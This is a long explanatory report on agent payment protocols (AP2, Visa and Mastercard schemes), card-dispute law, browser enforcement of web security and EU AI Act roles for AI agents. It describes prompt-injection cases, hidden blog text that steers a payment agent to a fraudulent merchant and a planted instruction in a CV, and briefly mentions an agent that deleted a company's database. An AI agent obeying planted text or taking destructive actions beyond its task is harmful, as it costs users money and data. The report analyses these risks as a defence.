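Card contracts bind the shop, the network and the bank, but they rest on the assumption that a person approved each purchase. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, and is asleep when it does. The bank receives a valid card credential and an amount, much as it would if the customer had clicked "buy", and cannot tell whether the customer wanted these tickets. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a banking conference that discussed how a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

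Payment and AI companies have responded with schemes in which the agent carries proof of its identity or permission. The proof is useful only if somebody checks it before the payment goes through.

### Four schemes and the companies behind them

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Its central idea is the mandate, a signed digital record of what an agent may buy and how much it may spend. Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning AP2 into a payment standard.

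In October 2025, Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps merchants recognise agents that Visa has approved (Visa, 2025). These agents sign their messages to merchants using the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth, so the signature identifies the agent but does not show what its user wanted.

Mastercard's Agent Pay limits the payment credential itself. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) describes tokens tied to one agent, a set of merchants and a consent policy, so the agent never holds the card number. Mastercard has also worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, which PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* describes as a tamper-proof log of actions the user authorised.

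OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor, published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 so that people could buy things inside ChatGPT. The shop receives a payment token that only it can use, up to a maximum amount and for a short period. In the original design, the user confirmed each purchase, and the shop remained the seller and handled returns.

| Scheme | Main function | Who controls it |
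|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | Proves what the user allowed | FIDO Alliance, after a donation by Google |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Identifies approved agents to merchants | Visa |
| Agent Pay | Limits where and how an agent can use a card | Mastercard |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Connects a shop's checkout to an AI assistant | OpenAI and Stripe |

The schemes overlap but do different jobs, so a shop might need several. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are working with the payment company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents, which would remove some of the duplication.

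It is hard to tell how many purchases use any of these schemes. Mastercard and the bank Santander completed a live agent payment in March 2026, which they called Europe's first within a regulated banking framework. AP2's documentation places fully delegated purchases in "the near future", and its sample programs use mock payment companies. Demand is uncertain too. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) describes shoppers who still want to make the final click themselves. AP2's designers acknowledge that an ordinary checkout often works well enough for those shoppers.

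### A $1,500 limit and an $847 ticket

Surapani and colleagues give an example of a fully delegated purchase. A user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday and lets it spend up to $1,500. The agent finds a ticket for $847 and pays with the user's stored card. The example has no signed mandate, but AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how one would work.

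1. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate lists what it may buy and from which merchants. The payment mandate sets the $1,500 limit, the permitted cards and the companies that may receive the money.
2. A screen that no AI model controls shows the drafts to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example. Software then signs both. These are "open" mandates, because they set limits without naming a final purchase. They also include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
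3. The user leaves. The agent chooses the $847 flight, and the airline returns a signed checkout that lists the flight and the price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this exact purchase. Each contains codes, calculated from the other documents, that tie it to the airline's checkout and to the limits the user approved.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the user's digital wallet. The wallet checks the signatures, the payee and the amount, then releases a payment token for this purchase only. The card network may make the same checks.
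6. The airline receives the token and the checkout mandates. It checks that they match its own checkout and the user's limits on merchants and items.
7. The airline's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The user's bank then approves or declines the charge.
8. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and the airline signs one for the order.

The user's bank has the smallest role. It may learn that an agent was involved, but AP2 does not require it to check a mandate. The wallet and the network receive the payment mandate, and the merchant receives the checkout mandate. Separating the mandates protects the user's privacy, since a bank has no need to know what a customer bought, but nobody outside the agent application automatically has the whole record.

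After a dispute, the two halves of the record can be matched by the codes that link them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how long each company must keep its half or how the others can obtain it. The record omits the user's original words and the web pages that the agent read.

In one version of AP2, the company that supplies the agent signs the mandate with its own key after the user approves it. The wallet and the airline then have to trust that the company showed the user the approval screen. This arrangement is simpler than giving every user a signing key, but it makes the signed mandate weaker evidence if the user later disputes the company's account.

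### What a mandate cannot express

A request for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday does not fit easily into AP2's standard limits, because none of them covers a route or a travel date. The limits cover amounts, merchants, cards and payment dates, and they identify goods by an item number.

The agent could search first and ask the user to sign a list of acceptable flights, but then the user would have to be present for part of the shopping. The mandate could instead name only the airline and a maximum price, but that would permit any ticket the airline sells for up to $1,500. The travel industry could also define a new kind of limit, as AP2 allows, but a merchant that didn't recognise it would have to reject the mandate or bring the user back. No merchant could reliably check that a flight was the cheapest, because an airline doesn't have all its rivals' prices.

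Surapani and colleagues argue that there is no standard way to turn "book the cheapest flight" into permission to charge $847, pass the user's authority from one agent to the next, or withdraw that authority halfway through a task. AP2 partly solves the first problem. It does not yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to a second agent, as happens in their flight-booking example. It relies largely on short expiry times to limit stale permissions.

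### When the law treats a purchase as unauthorised

If a purchase goes wrong, the user's legal position depends heavily on whether it was authorised. In the United States, Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. A use counts as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit.

Debit cards fall under Regulation E, whose official commentary is harsher on cardholders. Someone who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person spends more than they agreed, unless the cardholder has told the bank that the person may no longer use it. Neither regulation specifies how to treat a software agent. A bank could compare the agent to the co-worker. The user could reply that the agent, unlike the co-worker, had a signed spending limit that a wallet could check.

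EU law gives the user a better starting position. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a record that somebody used the card is not necessarily enough to prove consent. These rules resemble the American rule on cash machines that made banks more careful.

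PSD2 generally requires customers to authenticate an online payment in a way that ties their approval to a specific amount and payee, but an open mandate has only a limit. One possible solution is to treat the purchase as a charge the merchant initiates under an earlier approval, as with a subscription. The customer can then claim a refund within eight weeks if the approval named no exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes a feature of the 3-D Secure system that supports later payments of this kind, but notes that the feature's designers did not have consumer agents in mind.

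Card networks also impose terms by contract. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* reports that Visa requires cardholders to acknowledge their responsibility when they let an agent pay. This acknowledgement can't remove consumers' legal protections against unauthorised payments, but it could help a bank argue that the agent had authority. According to Chargeflow (2026), Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 added duties for companies that run agent platforms but no separate dispute rules, so the ordinary chargeback rules still apply.

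### A charge over the limit

If the agent tries to buy a $1,900 ticket, the wallet refuses to release a payment token because the price exceeds the $1,500 limit, no matter what the agent has read. A signed mandate handles this kind of overspending better than it handles other failures.

The check is less reliable if the agent buys two $847 tickets, because each purchase is within the limit but together they cost $1,694. AP2 forbids an agent to use the same open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, but it leaves much of the enforcement to the agent application, even though its threat model treats the agent as a potential attacker. Wallets and networks may reject the second purchase but don't have to. It would be safer to require wallets to treat a mandate as used up after one purchase unless the user had asked for more.

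AP2 has a budget limit for repeated purchases, which requires someone to keep a running total. Its documentation says the limit on a single payment should be a whole number of cents, but gives 100.50 as an example. A developer who confused the units could set a limit a hundred times too high.

If a $1,900 charge went through, an EU customer would have a strong claim to a refund because they consented to no more than $1,500. An American with a credit card would probably owe at most $50, provided they didn't take the flight. A debit card user might be treated like someone who lent their card to a co-worker who then overspent, and be liable for the full charge. An ordinary chargeback could leave the airline with the loss, even though AP2 makes the wallet responsible for checking the amount. No published network rule makes the wallet liable for skipping that check.

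### The wrong flight at a permitted price

Suppose the agent interprets "next Tuesday" as the Tuesday after the one the user meant, and buys an $847 ticket for that date. The airline would have to reject the purchase if the user had signed a mandate for one particular flight, but every check would succeed if the mandate named only the airline and the price.

The agent might also make the mistake before the user signs. The approval screen would then show the wrong flight, and a user who didn't notice would sign for it. The signed mandate would be good evidence for the airline. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how AP2 works with that shopping protocol, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business.

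According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the first legal question is whether the agent stayed within the authority the consumer gave it. That authority can be implied, so an agent told to reorder the usual groceries presumably has some freedom to choose between brands. For the flight, the user will probably bear the loss in both the United States and the EU, because the user approved a purchase within these limits and the airline supplied what the agent ordered. EU consumers have 14 days to return most goods bought online, but that right doesn't cover air tickets.

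American Express has made the clearest promise to pay for such mistakes, committing to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. These agents receive payment credentials only after the cardholder authenticates, according to tianpan.co. American Express issues many of its own cards, so it can make this promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard, which would need thousands of banks to take part. It also decides which agents to register, and paying for their errors gives it a reason to be selective. It is less clear how American Express will define an error, since a customer who regrets a purchase could easily blame the agent.

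### A purchase caused by a planted instruction

AP2's designers assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so they try to limit what a hijacked agent can buy. Suppose a travel blog contains hidden text that tells the agent to book through a fraudulent ticket agency. If the mandate names only two airlines, the wallet should refuse to pay the agency. If it permits any merchant, the agency can receive up to $1,500. That is a serious loss, but an agent with the card number could spend up to the card's limit.

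The attack is harder to stop if the agent reads the hidden text before it drafts the mandate. The agency's name may then appear on the approval screen, and the user has to notice that something is wrong, though a traveller may well not know the names of honest ticket agencies. The screen protects against a model that changes the terms after approval, but much less against one that proposes bad terms convincingly.

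The law is also least settled for this failure. Neither US nor EU payment law has a specific rule for a purchase that a stranger induced an authorised agent to make. US rules protect customers when a thief uses a stolen card, but in this case the attacker never had the card and the agent had permission to spend. An EU customer could argue that signing a set of limits is not consent to a fraudulent purchase, and the bank could answer that the payment met every condition the customer had set.

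The customer has a simpler claim if the agency never supplies a ticket, because existing chargeback rules cover undelivered goods no matter who chose the merchant. A claim is harder to make if hidden text steers the agent to a genuine but overpriced ticket, because the customer has received what the agent bought and the airline did nothing wrong.

### Costs and disputes for merchants

Merchants have to decide whether to support these schemes before anyone knows who will pay for mistakes. In a survey for Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), 44% of merchants wanted strong protection against unauthorised transactions. They also preferred tools built into the payment systems they already use. AP2's designers warn that a separate integration for each company's agents would be expensive and keep smaller shops out. A common standard would help, but a shop must still produce signed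 checkouts and verify mandates, or pay its processor to do so.

A merchant may have trouble using a mandate as evidence in a dispute. TinyFish's *The Dispute File Is the Spec* lists what Visa accepts from a merchant defending an online sale, such as proof that the device and card credential match an earlier undisputed purchase. An agent that runs on its provider's computers and pays with a fresh token might match neither. TinyFish found no field for a mandate in the networks' public dispute guides, so a merchant that verified one has no standard way to submit it. TinyFish supplies tools for web agents, and the dispute companies that make similar complaints sell help with chargebacks, but others can easily confirm that the field is missing.

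The networks also monitor each merchant's number of disputes, and too many can lead to penalties. Chargeflow reports that Visa has set no separate thresholds for agent purchases. A merchant that accepts purchases from agents could therefore be penalized for the agents' mistakes, much as some merchants paid for counterfeit fraud while they waited for their chip terminals to be certified.

There appears to be no public count of disputed agent purchases. TinyFish notes that neither Visa nor Mastercard had a specific dispute code for them, which would make such a count difficult even for the networks. Mastercard cites a finding that 78% of financial institutions expect agent purchases to increase fraud significantly, but this forecast doesn't measure actual losses. Adding a dispute code would be an easy first step towards collecting real figures.

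### Evidence in the protocol and refusal at the wallet

AP2 carries the user's limits, and the executing services (the wallet, processor and merchant) decide whether to proceed. This is stronger than a tool protocol that relies on the agent application to obtain consent, because the wallet can withhold the money until it receives a valid mandate. AP2 also gives the services a record of what the user agreed to, which the email host in the calendar example lacked.

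The arrangement works only if the agent has no other way to pay. UCP applies mandates only when both the shop and the agent's platform support them. If a browser agent also has a saved card number, a planted instruction can send it to a shop that doesn't support AP2. Agent Pay's restricted tokens keep the card number away from the agent, so the two designs work better together than alone.

The split also works better for some errors than others. A wallet can easily enforce a spending limit, and a merchant can enforce an item number. A network could turn these checks into a liability rule about as simple as the one for chip cards. A wallet that ignored a signed limit would pay for the excess, and a merchant that sold an item outside the mandate would refund it. Such a rule would not help if an agent misread "next Tuesday" when booking a flight, because the wallet and the airline would both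 have carried out their checks correctly. The agent's developer is usually best placed to prevent that error, for example by having the agent state the full date and ask the user to confirm it. Visa's new duties for agent platforms bring these developers within the network's rules, but no published Visa rule makes them pay for a misunderstood request.

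## How browsers enforced web security that sites had left optional

Card networks can write a security rule into the contracts of everyone who takes cards. Browser makers have no contracts with most websites, but they decide which sites Chrome, Firefox or Safari will open without a warning. They used that power to help turn a mostly unencrypted web into an almost entirely encrypted one. They let each site choose whether to adopt a second security standard, and it has achieved much less. Many of MCP's protections are also optional, so the contrast helps predict how they might fare.

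### How a browser checks a website's certificate

When somebody opens a bank's website, the browser has to verify that it has connected to the bank's computer. Otherwise it might encrypt the customer's password and send it to a thief. The site proves its identity with a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a public key. A certificate authority (CA) checks that the applicant controls the name and then signs the certificate. Encrypted web connections, known as HTTPS, depend on these certificates.

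Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, describes how the browser follows a chain of signatures.

1. The site sends its own certificate, which a CA has signed using an intermediate certificate.
2. The browser checks that signature, then checks the signature on the intermediate certificate, which comes from the CA's root certificate.
3. The browser looks for the root on a list of trusted roots that it already holds. If the root is there and the signatures are valid, the page opens. If not, the user gets a warning.

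Any CA on the browser's list can vouch for any site. Even if a bank chooses its own CA carefully, a thief could impersonate the bank using a certificate from a careless CA that the bank has never dealt with. The bank can do little about this, but the browser maker can remove the careless CA from the list. The browser also checks the certificate on every visit, whereas PCI DSS relies on periodic assessments.

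### Removing a certificate authority

In August 2011, attackers were intercepting connections to Google with a fraudulent certificate from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (CA). Infosecurity Magazine reports more than 500 fraudulent DigiNotar certificates, including some in the names of the CIA and MI6. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted CAs. In its advisory (Mozilla, 2011), it told the affected sites to find another CA.

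Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains why the removal was permanent. DigiNotar had discovered and revoked some of the fraudulent certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own website. Nobody knew how far the breach extended. DigiNotar also issued certificates for a Dutch government programme, and the government asked Mozilla to exempt them because its security team believed they were safe, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in Turner's *DigiNotar patch erroneously blocks one of the two Staat der Nederlanden roots* (2011). Mozilla later banned those certificates too.

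Symantec was harder to remove because it sold certificates under several well-known brands, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes an investigation, begun that January, which found that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations. Google had lost confidence in Symantec, but an immediate ban would have broken the sites of Symantec's customers, so Chrome withdrew trust in stages. From April 2018 it rejected Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and from October 2018 it rejected nearly all the rest. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, instead of building a new system.

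Symantec's customers had done nothing wrong, but they had to replace their certificates. Those who renewed from its old system in the autumn of 2017 had to replace their certificates again within about a year. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned customers who still had the old certificates that their sites would stop working in major browsers.

Browser makers also began to require CAs to record their certificates in public logs, a system known as Certificate Transparency. Anyone can search these logs, so a company can find certificates for its site that it never requested. The logs don't prevent a CA from issuing a bad certificate, but if browsers reject certificates that aren't logged, an attacker can't use one without it appearing in a public log. A CA would then find it much harder to keep quiet for six weeks.

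Browsers can now block unsafe certificates within a day. On Saturday 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that eight intermediate certificates of another CA, eMudhra, had keys generated with too little randomness. Anyone who worked out the keys could have impersonated any website. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes a block that reached Chrome users without a browser update or restart. Firefox also blocked the certificates that day.

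### From a label to a question

A trustworthy CA does not protect visitors to a site that has no certificate. According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), only about 30 to 45% of the pages people opened in Chrome in 2015 used HTTPS. By about 2020 the share had risen to 95 to 99%, and it has changed little since.

Chrome put pressure on the remaining sites by marking unencrypted pages "Not Secure" in the address bar. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the label was weak. Users often miss it, and it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. Some unencrypted connections are also too brief for the label to appear, for example when a site immediately redirects the visitor to its encrypted version.

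Chrome imposed its strictest measure last, after nearly all sites had adopted encryption. In October 2026 it began asking all users by default before opening an unencrypted site, which had been an optional setting since 2022. This would hardly have worked in 2015, when most page loads would have triggered the question and users would have learned to dismiss it. In a test before the change, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

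Google also exempted private addresses, such as those used for home router setup pages. Thousands of home networks use the same address, 192.168.0.1, so no CA can verify who owns it. Warning people about a fault that nobody can easily fix would have annoyed them without improving security much.

Free certificates probably did as much to spread encryption as the warnings did. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, issues certificates at no charge, and software on the site's server can request and renew them automatically. In the 2025 edition of Web Almanac's *Security*, a survey of millions of websites, 52.6% of sites used a Let's Encrypt certificate. Without a free option, the "Not Secure" label would have pushed small sites to pay for certificates, much as small shops had to buy chip terminals. We can't tell from the growth figures how much was due to the warnings and how much to the price, but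 each surely made the other more effective.

### Certificates that expire sooner

Automatic renewal has since become almost necessary. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47. A shorter lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen key.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Minimum certificates needed per year |
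|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 1 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 2 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 4 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 8 |

An employee can renew one certificate a year by hand. Eight renewals a year for each of several hundred sites would be tedious, and a single mistake would take a site offline. The more frequent renewals will barely affect sites that automated the job years ago.

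Browsers initiated the change, although CAs also voted on it. Postbox Services' *TLS certificate lifetimes* reports that Apple proposed it and that Chrome, Mozilla and one CA, Sectigo, endorsed it. DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity* calls it a "browser-sponsored ballot". Browsers can also enforce the new limit. Stanford University's *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations* tells staff that most major browsers flag, or soon will flag, sites whose certificates exceed it.

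### A standard that each site has to complete

Content Security Policy (CSP) deals with a different danger, called cross-site scripting. Suppose a shop displays customers' reviews, and an attacker posts one that contains a short program, or script. The shop's software should remove the script, but a bug lets it through. The next visitor's browser then runs it as though the shop had written it, and the script can act in the visitor's account. Prompt injection is similar, since in both attacks software follows instructions that a stranger has hidden in ordinary content.

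With CSP, the shop can send the browser a list of the scripts it intends to run. The simplest version is one line that accompanies the page:

`Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self'`

This makes the browser run only script files from the shop's own site. The attacker's script is part of the review's text, so the browser doesn't run it even though the shop's software failed to remove it.

Unfortunately, the same line blocks any script that the shop's developers wrote directly into their pages, along with scripts from outside companies that handle payments or count visitors. A developer who finds half the site broken can move all those scripts into separate files, which may take weeks, or add the keyword `'unsafe-inline'`. The keyword permits any script inside the page, including the attacker's, so the policy no longer stops this attack.

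In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google (2016) found that this kind of failure was almost universal. They searched Google's index of about 100 billion pages and found CSP on 1,680,867 hosts (roughly, websites), which used 26,011 different policies. On 99.34% of those hosts, the policy gave no protection against cross-site scripting. Some policies were meant for other uses, such as forcing a page to load everything over HTTPS, but 94.68% of those that did try to restrict scripts were also ineffective.

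Carelessness was only part of the cause. Many developers had worked hard on their lists of trusted domains, but 14 of the 15 most commonly trusted domains contained something an attacker could exploit. For instance, some offered data in a form that let the requester choose which function would run. A shop that trusted such a domain gave attackers a way around its protections, and its developers would have had to inspect another company's website to find out.

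Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended replacing lists of domains with a nonce, a random value that the server generates each time it sends a page. The server puts the nonce in the policy and on every script the site has approved. An attacker who puts a script in a review can't predict the nonce, so the browser won't run that script.

These results are ten years old, and CSP has improved since. Web Almanac found a policy on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. But among sites with rules for scripts, 92% included `'unsafe-inline'` and only about 20% used nonces. The 92% somewhat overstates the problem, because browsers ignore the keyword in some policies, including those that combine it with a nonce. Report URI (2026), a company that sells CSP monitoring, found the keyword in 46.8% of the 170,057 policies on the million most popular sites, but it counted all policies, including those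 without rules for scripts.

CSP can work well for a company that puts in the effort. Report URI notes that cross-site scripting accounted for 30% of Google's payments to people who reported security flaws in 2018, and 4.1% in 2023, after Google had moved its products to strict policies. A fall of that size is encouraging, although Google made other changes in those years, and the share could also have fallen because other kinds of flaw became more common. But most sites have nobody with the expertise of the Google researchers who wrote the 2016 study.

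### Why browsers could impose one and not the other

Web Almanac found HTTPS on 97.3% of mobile home pages, more than four times the share of sites with any Content Security Policy (CSP). One reason is that a few browser makers could put pressure on every site by changing a default. Each site then had to get a certificate or have browsers warn its visitors. Without a CSP, browsers allow everything by default. Customers can't tell a shop with no policy, or a useless one, from a shop with an excellent policy, so the shop loses no sales by doing nothing.

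The browser makers could in theory have reversed that default too, and blocked scripts on every site that lacked a strict policy. That would have broken much of the web, because a browser cannot tell the shop's own script from the attacker's. The right list of scripts is different for every site, and only its developers know it. A valid certificate, by contrast, is the same kind of thing for every site, so a free tool can fetch one and the browser can check it without knowing what the site is for.

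Some companies between the browser and the site can add protections on the site's behalf. Web Almanac found that nearly 96% of sites made with GoDaddy's website builder send a CSP, because GoDaddy sends it for them. Those sites may still not have good rules for scripts, since the most common policies across the web only force encryption or stop other sites from embedding the page. A platform can apply those policies in the same way for all its customers.

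### The power this gives browser makers

The main objection to enforcement by browsers is that a site Chrome refuses to open has nowhere to appeal. *Symantec Legacy PKI*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the removal of Symantec as a consensus among browsers. Rapid7 (2017), a security company, gave a slightly different account, in which Mozilla had agreed to match whatever timetable Google chose. Google was not obliged to listen to objections, though it did, and it settled on later dates than it had first proposed.

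The newest example is more troubling in one respect, because affected sites have to act on a private company's word. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting CAs whose keys use a common kind of cryptography called P-256. Visitors to affected sites will get a full-page warning. Hurst estimates that about 23% of current certificates depend on such a CA. Google gave 102 days' notice and referred to "increased urgency" without explaining what had changed. The day before, American security agencies had warned about new findings that affect cryptography, also without naming an algorithm. There may be an excellent reason for the silence, since details could help attackers.

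Browser makers have mostly used this power well. Their rules are public and apply to everyone, and continuing to trust DigiNotar and Symantec would have left every user exposed to CAs that had concealed or tolerated serious failures. The Dutch government's request for an exemption was reasonable given the evidence it had, but a browser maker that made exceptions for governments would soon have received many more requests.

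### Whether agent applications could do the same

The agent application is the closest equivalent to the browser because it can also refuse to connect to a server. It could follow Chrome's example by first labelling servers that ignore a rule, then asking the user about them, and finally refusing to connect to them once few such servers were left.

This would work for rules that resemble the certificate check. An application can see whether a server demands an access token before handing over private data, and whether an authorisation server identifies itself in its replies. The correct behaviour is the same for a calendar as for a bank. Other rules resemble CSP. An application can't tell from outside whether a server has "proper access controls", as MCP requires, or whether a tool labelled read-only really is. It also can't use a general rule to determine which actions belong to a user's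 task. Browser-style enforcement would therefore improve logins and identity checks, but it would not have stopped the calendar assistant's salary email.

Free certificates suggest that making it easy to comply matters as much as the penalty for not complying. A volunteer who maintains an MCP server is unlikely to build a login system because an application starts displaying a warning. If a hosting company or the official SDKs supplied a login system that worked without configuration, the warning would be much fairer and probably more effective.

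It is less clear that agent applications are few enough, and there seems to be no public count of them. A handful of products, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor, have very large audiences, but any developer can build another with a library like LangChain. The eMudhra case shows how protection reaches some programs late when there are many of them. Jackson (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, records that Apple and Microsoft had joined Chrome and Firefox in blocking the certificates by 20 October. Many programming tools don't receive these blocks and needed their own updates. Node.js, which runs a great deal of web software, and the copy of curl that comes with every Mac still hadn't been updated. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used curl, so an agent working from a command line may already lack protection that a person using a browser has.

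Not every agent application would have to take part, however. Sites bought certificates to keep Chrome's users, and the certificates also protected people using every other browser. Similarly, if a few large agent applications refused servers without logins, the operators who added logins would also protect users of smaller applications. The large applications would have to act at about the same time to avoid losing users to each other. Browser makers can coordinate such changes through the CA/Browser Forum, and agent developers could perhaps do the same through the foundation that runs MCP.

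They would also gain the browsers' power, and they may be more tempted to abuse it. A company whose application recommends shops or sells its own tools could call a competitor's server unsafe. A published technical test that any server operator can run would make this harder than a directory in which the company approves each entry by its own judgement.

The hardest case is a company that makes both the model and the application, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and so has to enforce safety controls on its own product. The P-256 rule is a hopeful precedent. Google makes Chrome and also runs a CA, Google Trust Services, which issued about two-thirds of the affected certificates. Hurst, who founded that CA, says all nine of its intermediate certificates of this general type use P-256, so it has no spare of the same type to switch to. Google still imposed the rule on its own staff, during weeks when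 many technical teams avoid making changes.

The sacrifice was limited, since nearly all the affected certificates will expire before the deadline and sites can replace them at an ordinary renewal. A stricter check on an agent hurts its maker more, because every wrongly refused action makes the product look worse than its rivals. Google's conduct is also unusually easy to check. Hurst could count the certificates in the public logs, and anyone else could have spotted an exemption for Google's own CA. Agents have no such logs. Anthropic published auto mode's unflattering miss rate, but nobody outside the company could have calculated it.

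## How the law divides responsibility among providers, deployers and services

Google voluntarily imposed the P-256 rule on its own certificate authority. Legislators can impose rules on companies that wouldn't adopt them voluntarily, and can decide who compensates the victim when every check fails. So far, legislators have written many more rules for the companies that build and use agents than for the services that carry out agents' actions.

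### Three roles in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes its three main roles. A model provider supplies a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task. A system provider turns a model into a product, which for agents usually means making the agent application. A deployer uses the product under its own authority. Anthropic is both model provider and system provider for Claude Code, whereas the company behind Cursor is the system provider of an agent that can run on Anthropic's model. Nannini and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the model provider and system provider may be separate legal entities with different obligations. Someone who uses an agent for private errands has no role under the Act, because its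 definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

The Act has no category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives the preliminary view that the existing definitions cover them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as an AI system because it usually has some kind of interface. The rules for models and the rules for systems start to apply at different times.

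| Rules | Who has to follow them | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models | Model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency towards people who deal with an AI | Mainly system providers | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | System providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | System providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

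The high-risk rules for the listed areas were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them six days before they took effect. Its official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that would assess compliance. Under a further concession, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules will apply to most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. The provision doesn't specify whether replacing an agent's model with a newer one is such a change, and agent developers do this every few months.

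Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Outside regulated products, an agent counts as high-risk if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice. An agent sold only for programming or shopping would normally fall outside all eight. The PocketOS accident, for example, involved a coding agent and a car rental database.

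General-purpose agents are harder to classify because people can use them for almost anything. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a disclaimer in the terms won't be enough if the provider's other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This rule is sensible because one sentence of small print could otherwise exempt a product from the law's main requirements.

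The providers of the most capable models have additional duties, which a voluntary code of practice spells out. They must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also test their models with the kind of tools an agent would have. These duties are demanding, but they concern disasters, so a provider could meet them fully even if its model sometimes made smaller mistakes, such as deleting the wrong disk.

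### A hiring agent built on another company's model

Suppose a software company builds a recruitment agent on Google's Gemini, and a hotel chain uses it to sort applications, book interviews and send rejections. Google is the model provider, the software company is the system provider and the hotel chain is the deployer. Recruitment is one of the eight areas, so the agent is high-risk.

Article 14 of the Act requires the software company to design the agent so that people can effectively oversee it while it runs. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the amended text, the company can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the hotel chain to put in place, or both. The hotel's staff must be able to understand the agent's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control.

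A stop button is less useful for an agent than for a slower machine, since the agent might send 200 rejections before anybody presses it. The software company also cannot guarantee that staff can reverse an action, because that often depends on the executing service, and Article 14 places no duty on that service. For emails, the software company could solve the problem itself by making the agent wait a day before sending rejections.

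The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, but awareness seems a weak remedy for approval fatigue. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight does not suit systems meant to operate largely without people. For example, a hotel would save little by using the hiring agent if it had to review every rejection carefully.

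Article 26 sets out the hotel chain's duties as deployer. It must follow the software company's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and monitor the agent. If the hotel chain has reason to think the agent presents a serious risk, it must stop using the agent and inform the software company and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using the agent. It must make sure that input data is relevant and representative, but only as far as it controls that data, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The hotel chain doesn't write the applicants' CVs, and one of them could contain a planted instruction.

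The European Commission's *Article 25* determines when these roles change. Suppose the hotel had instead bought a general-purpose office agent that wasn't classified as high-risk, and a manager set it to work screening applicants. The hotel has changed the agent's intended purpose, so the hotel becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties the software company had in the first example. Few hotel managers would expect a new instruction to have this effect.

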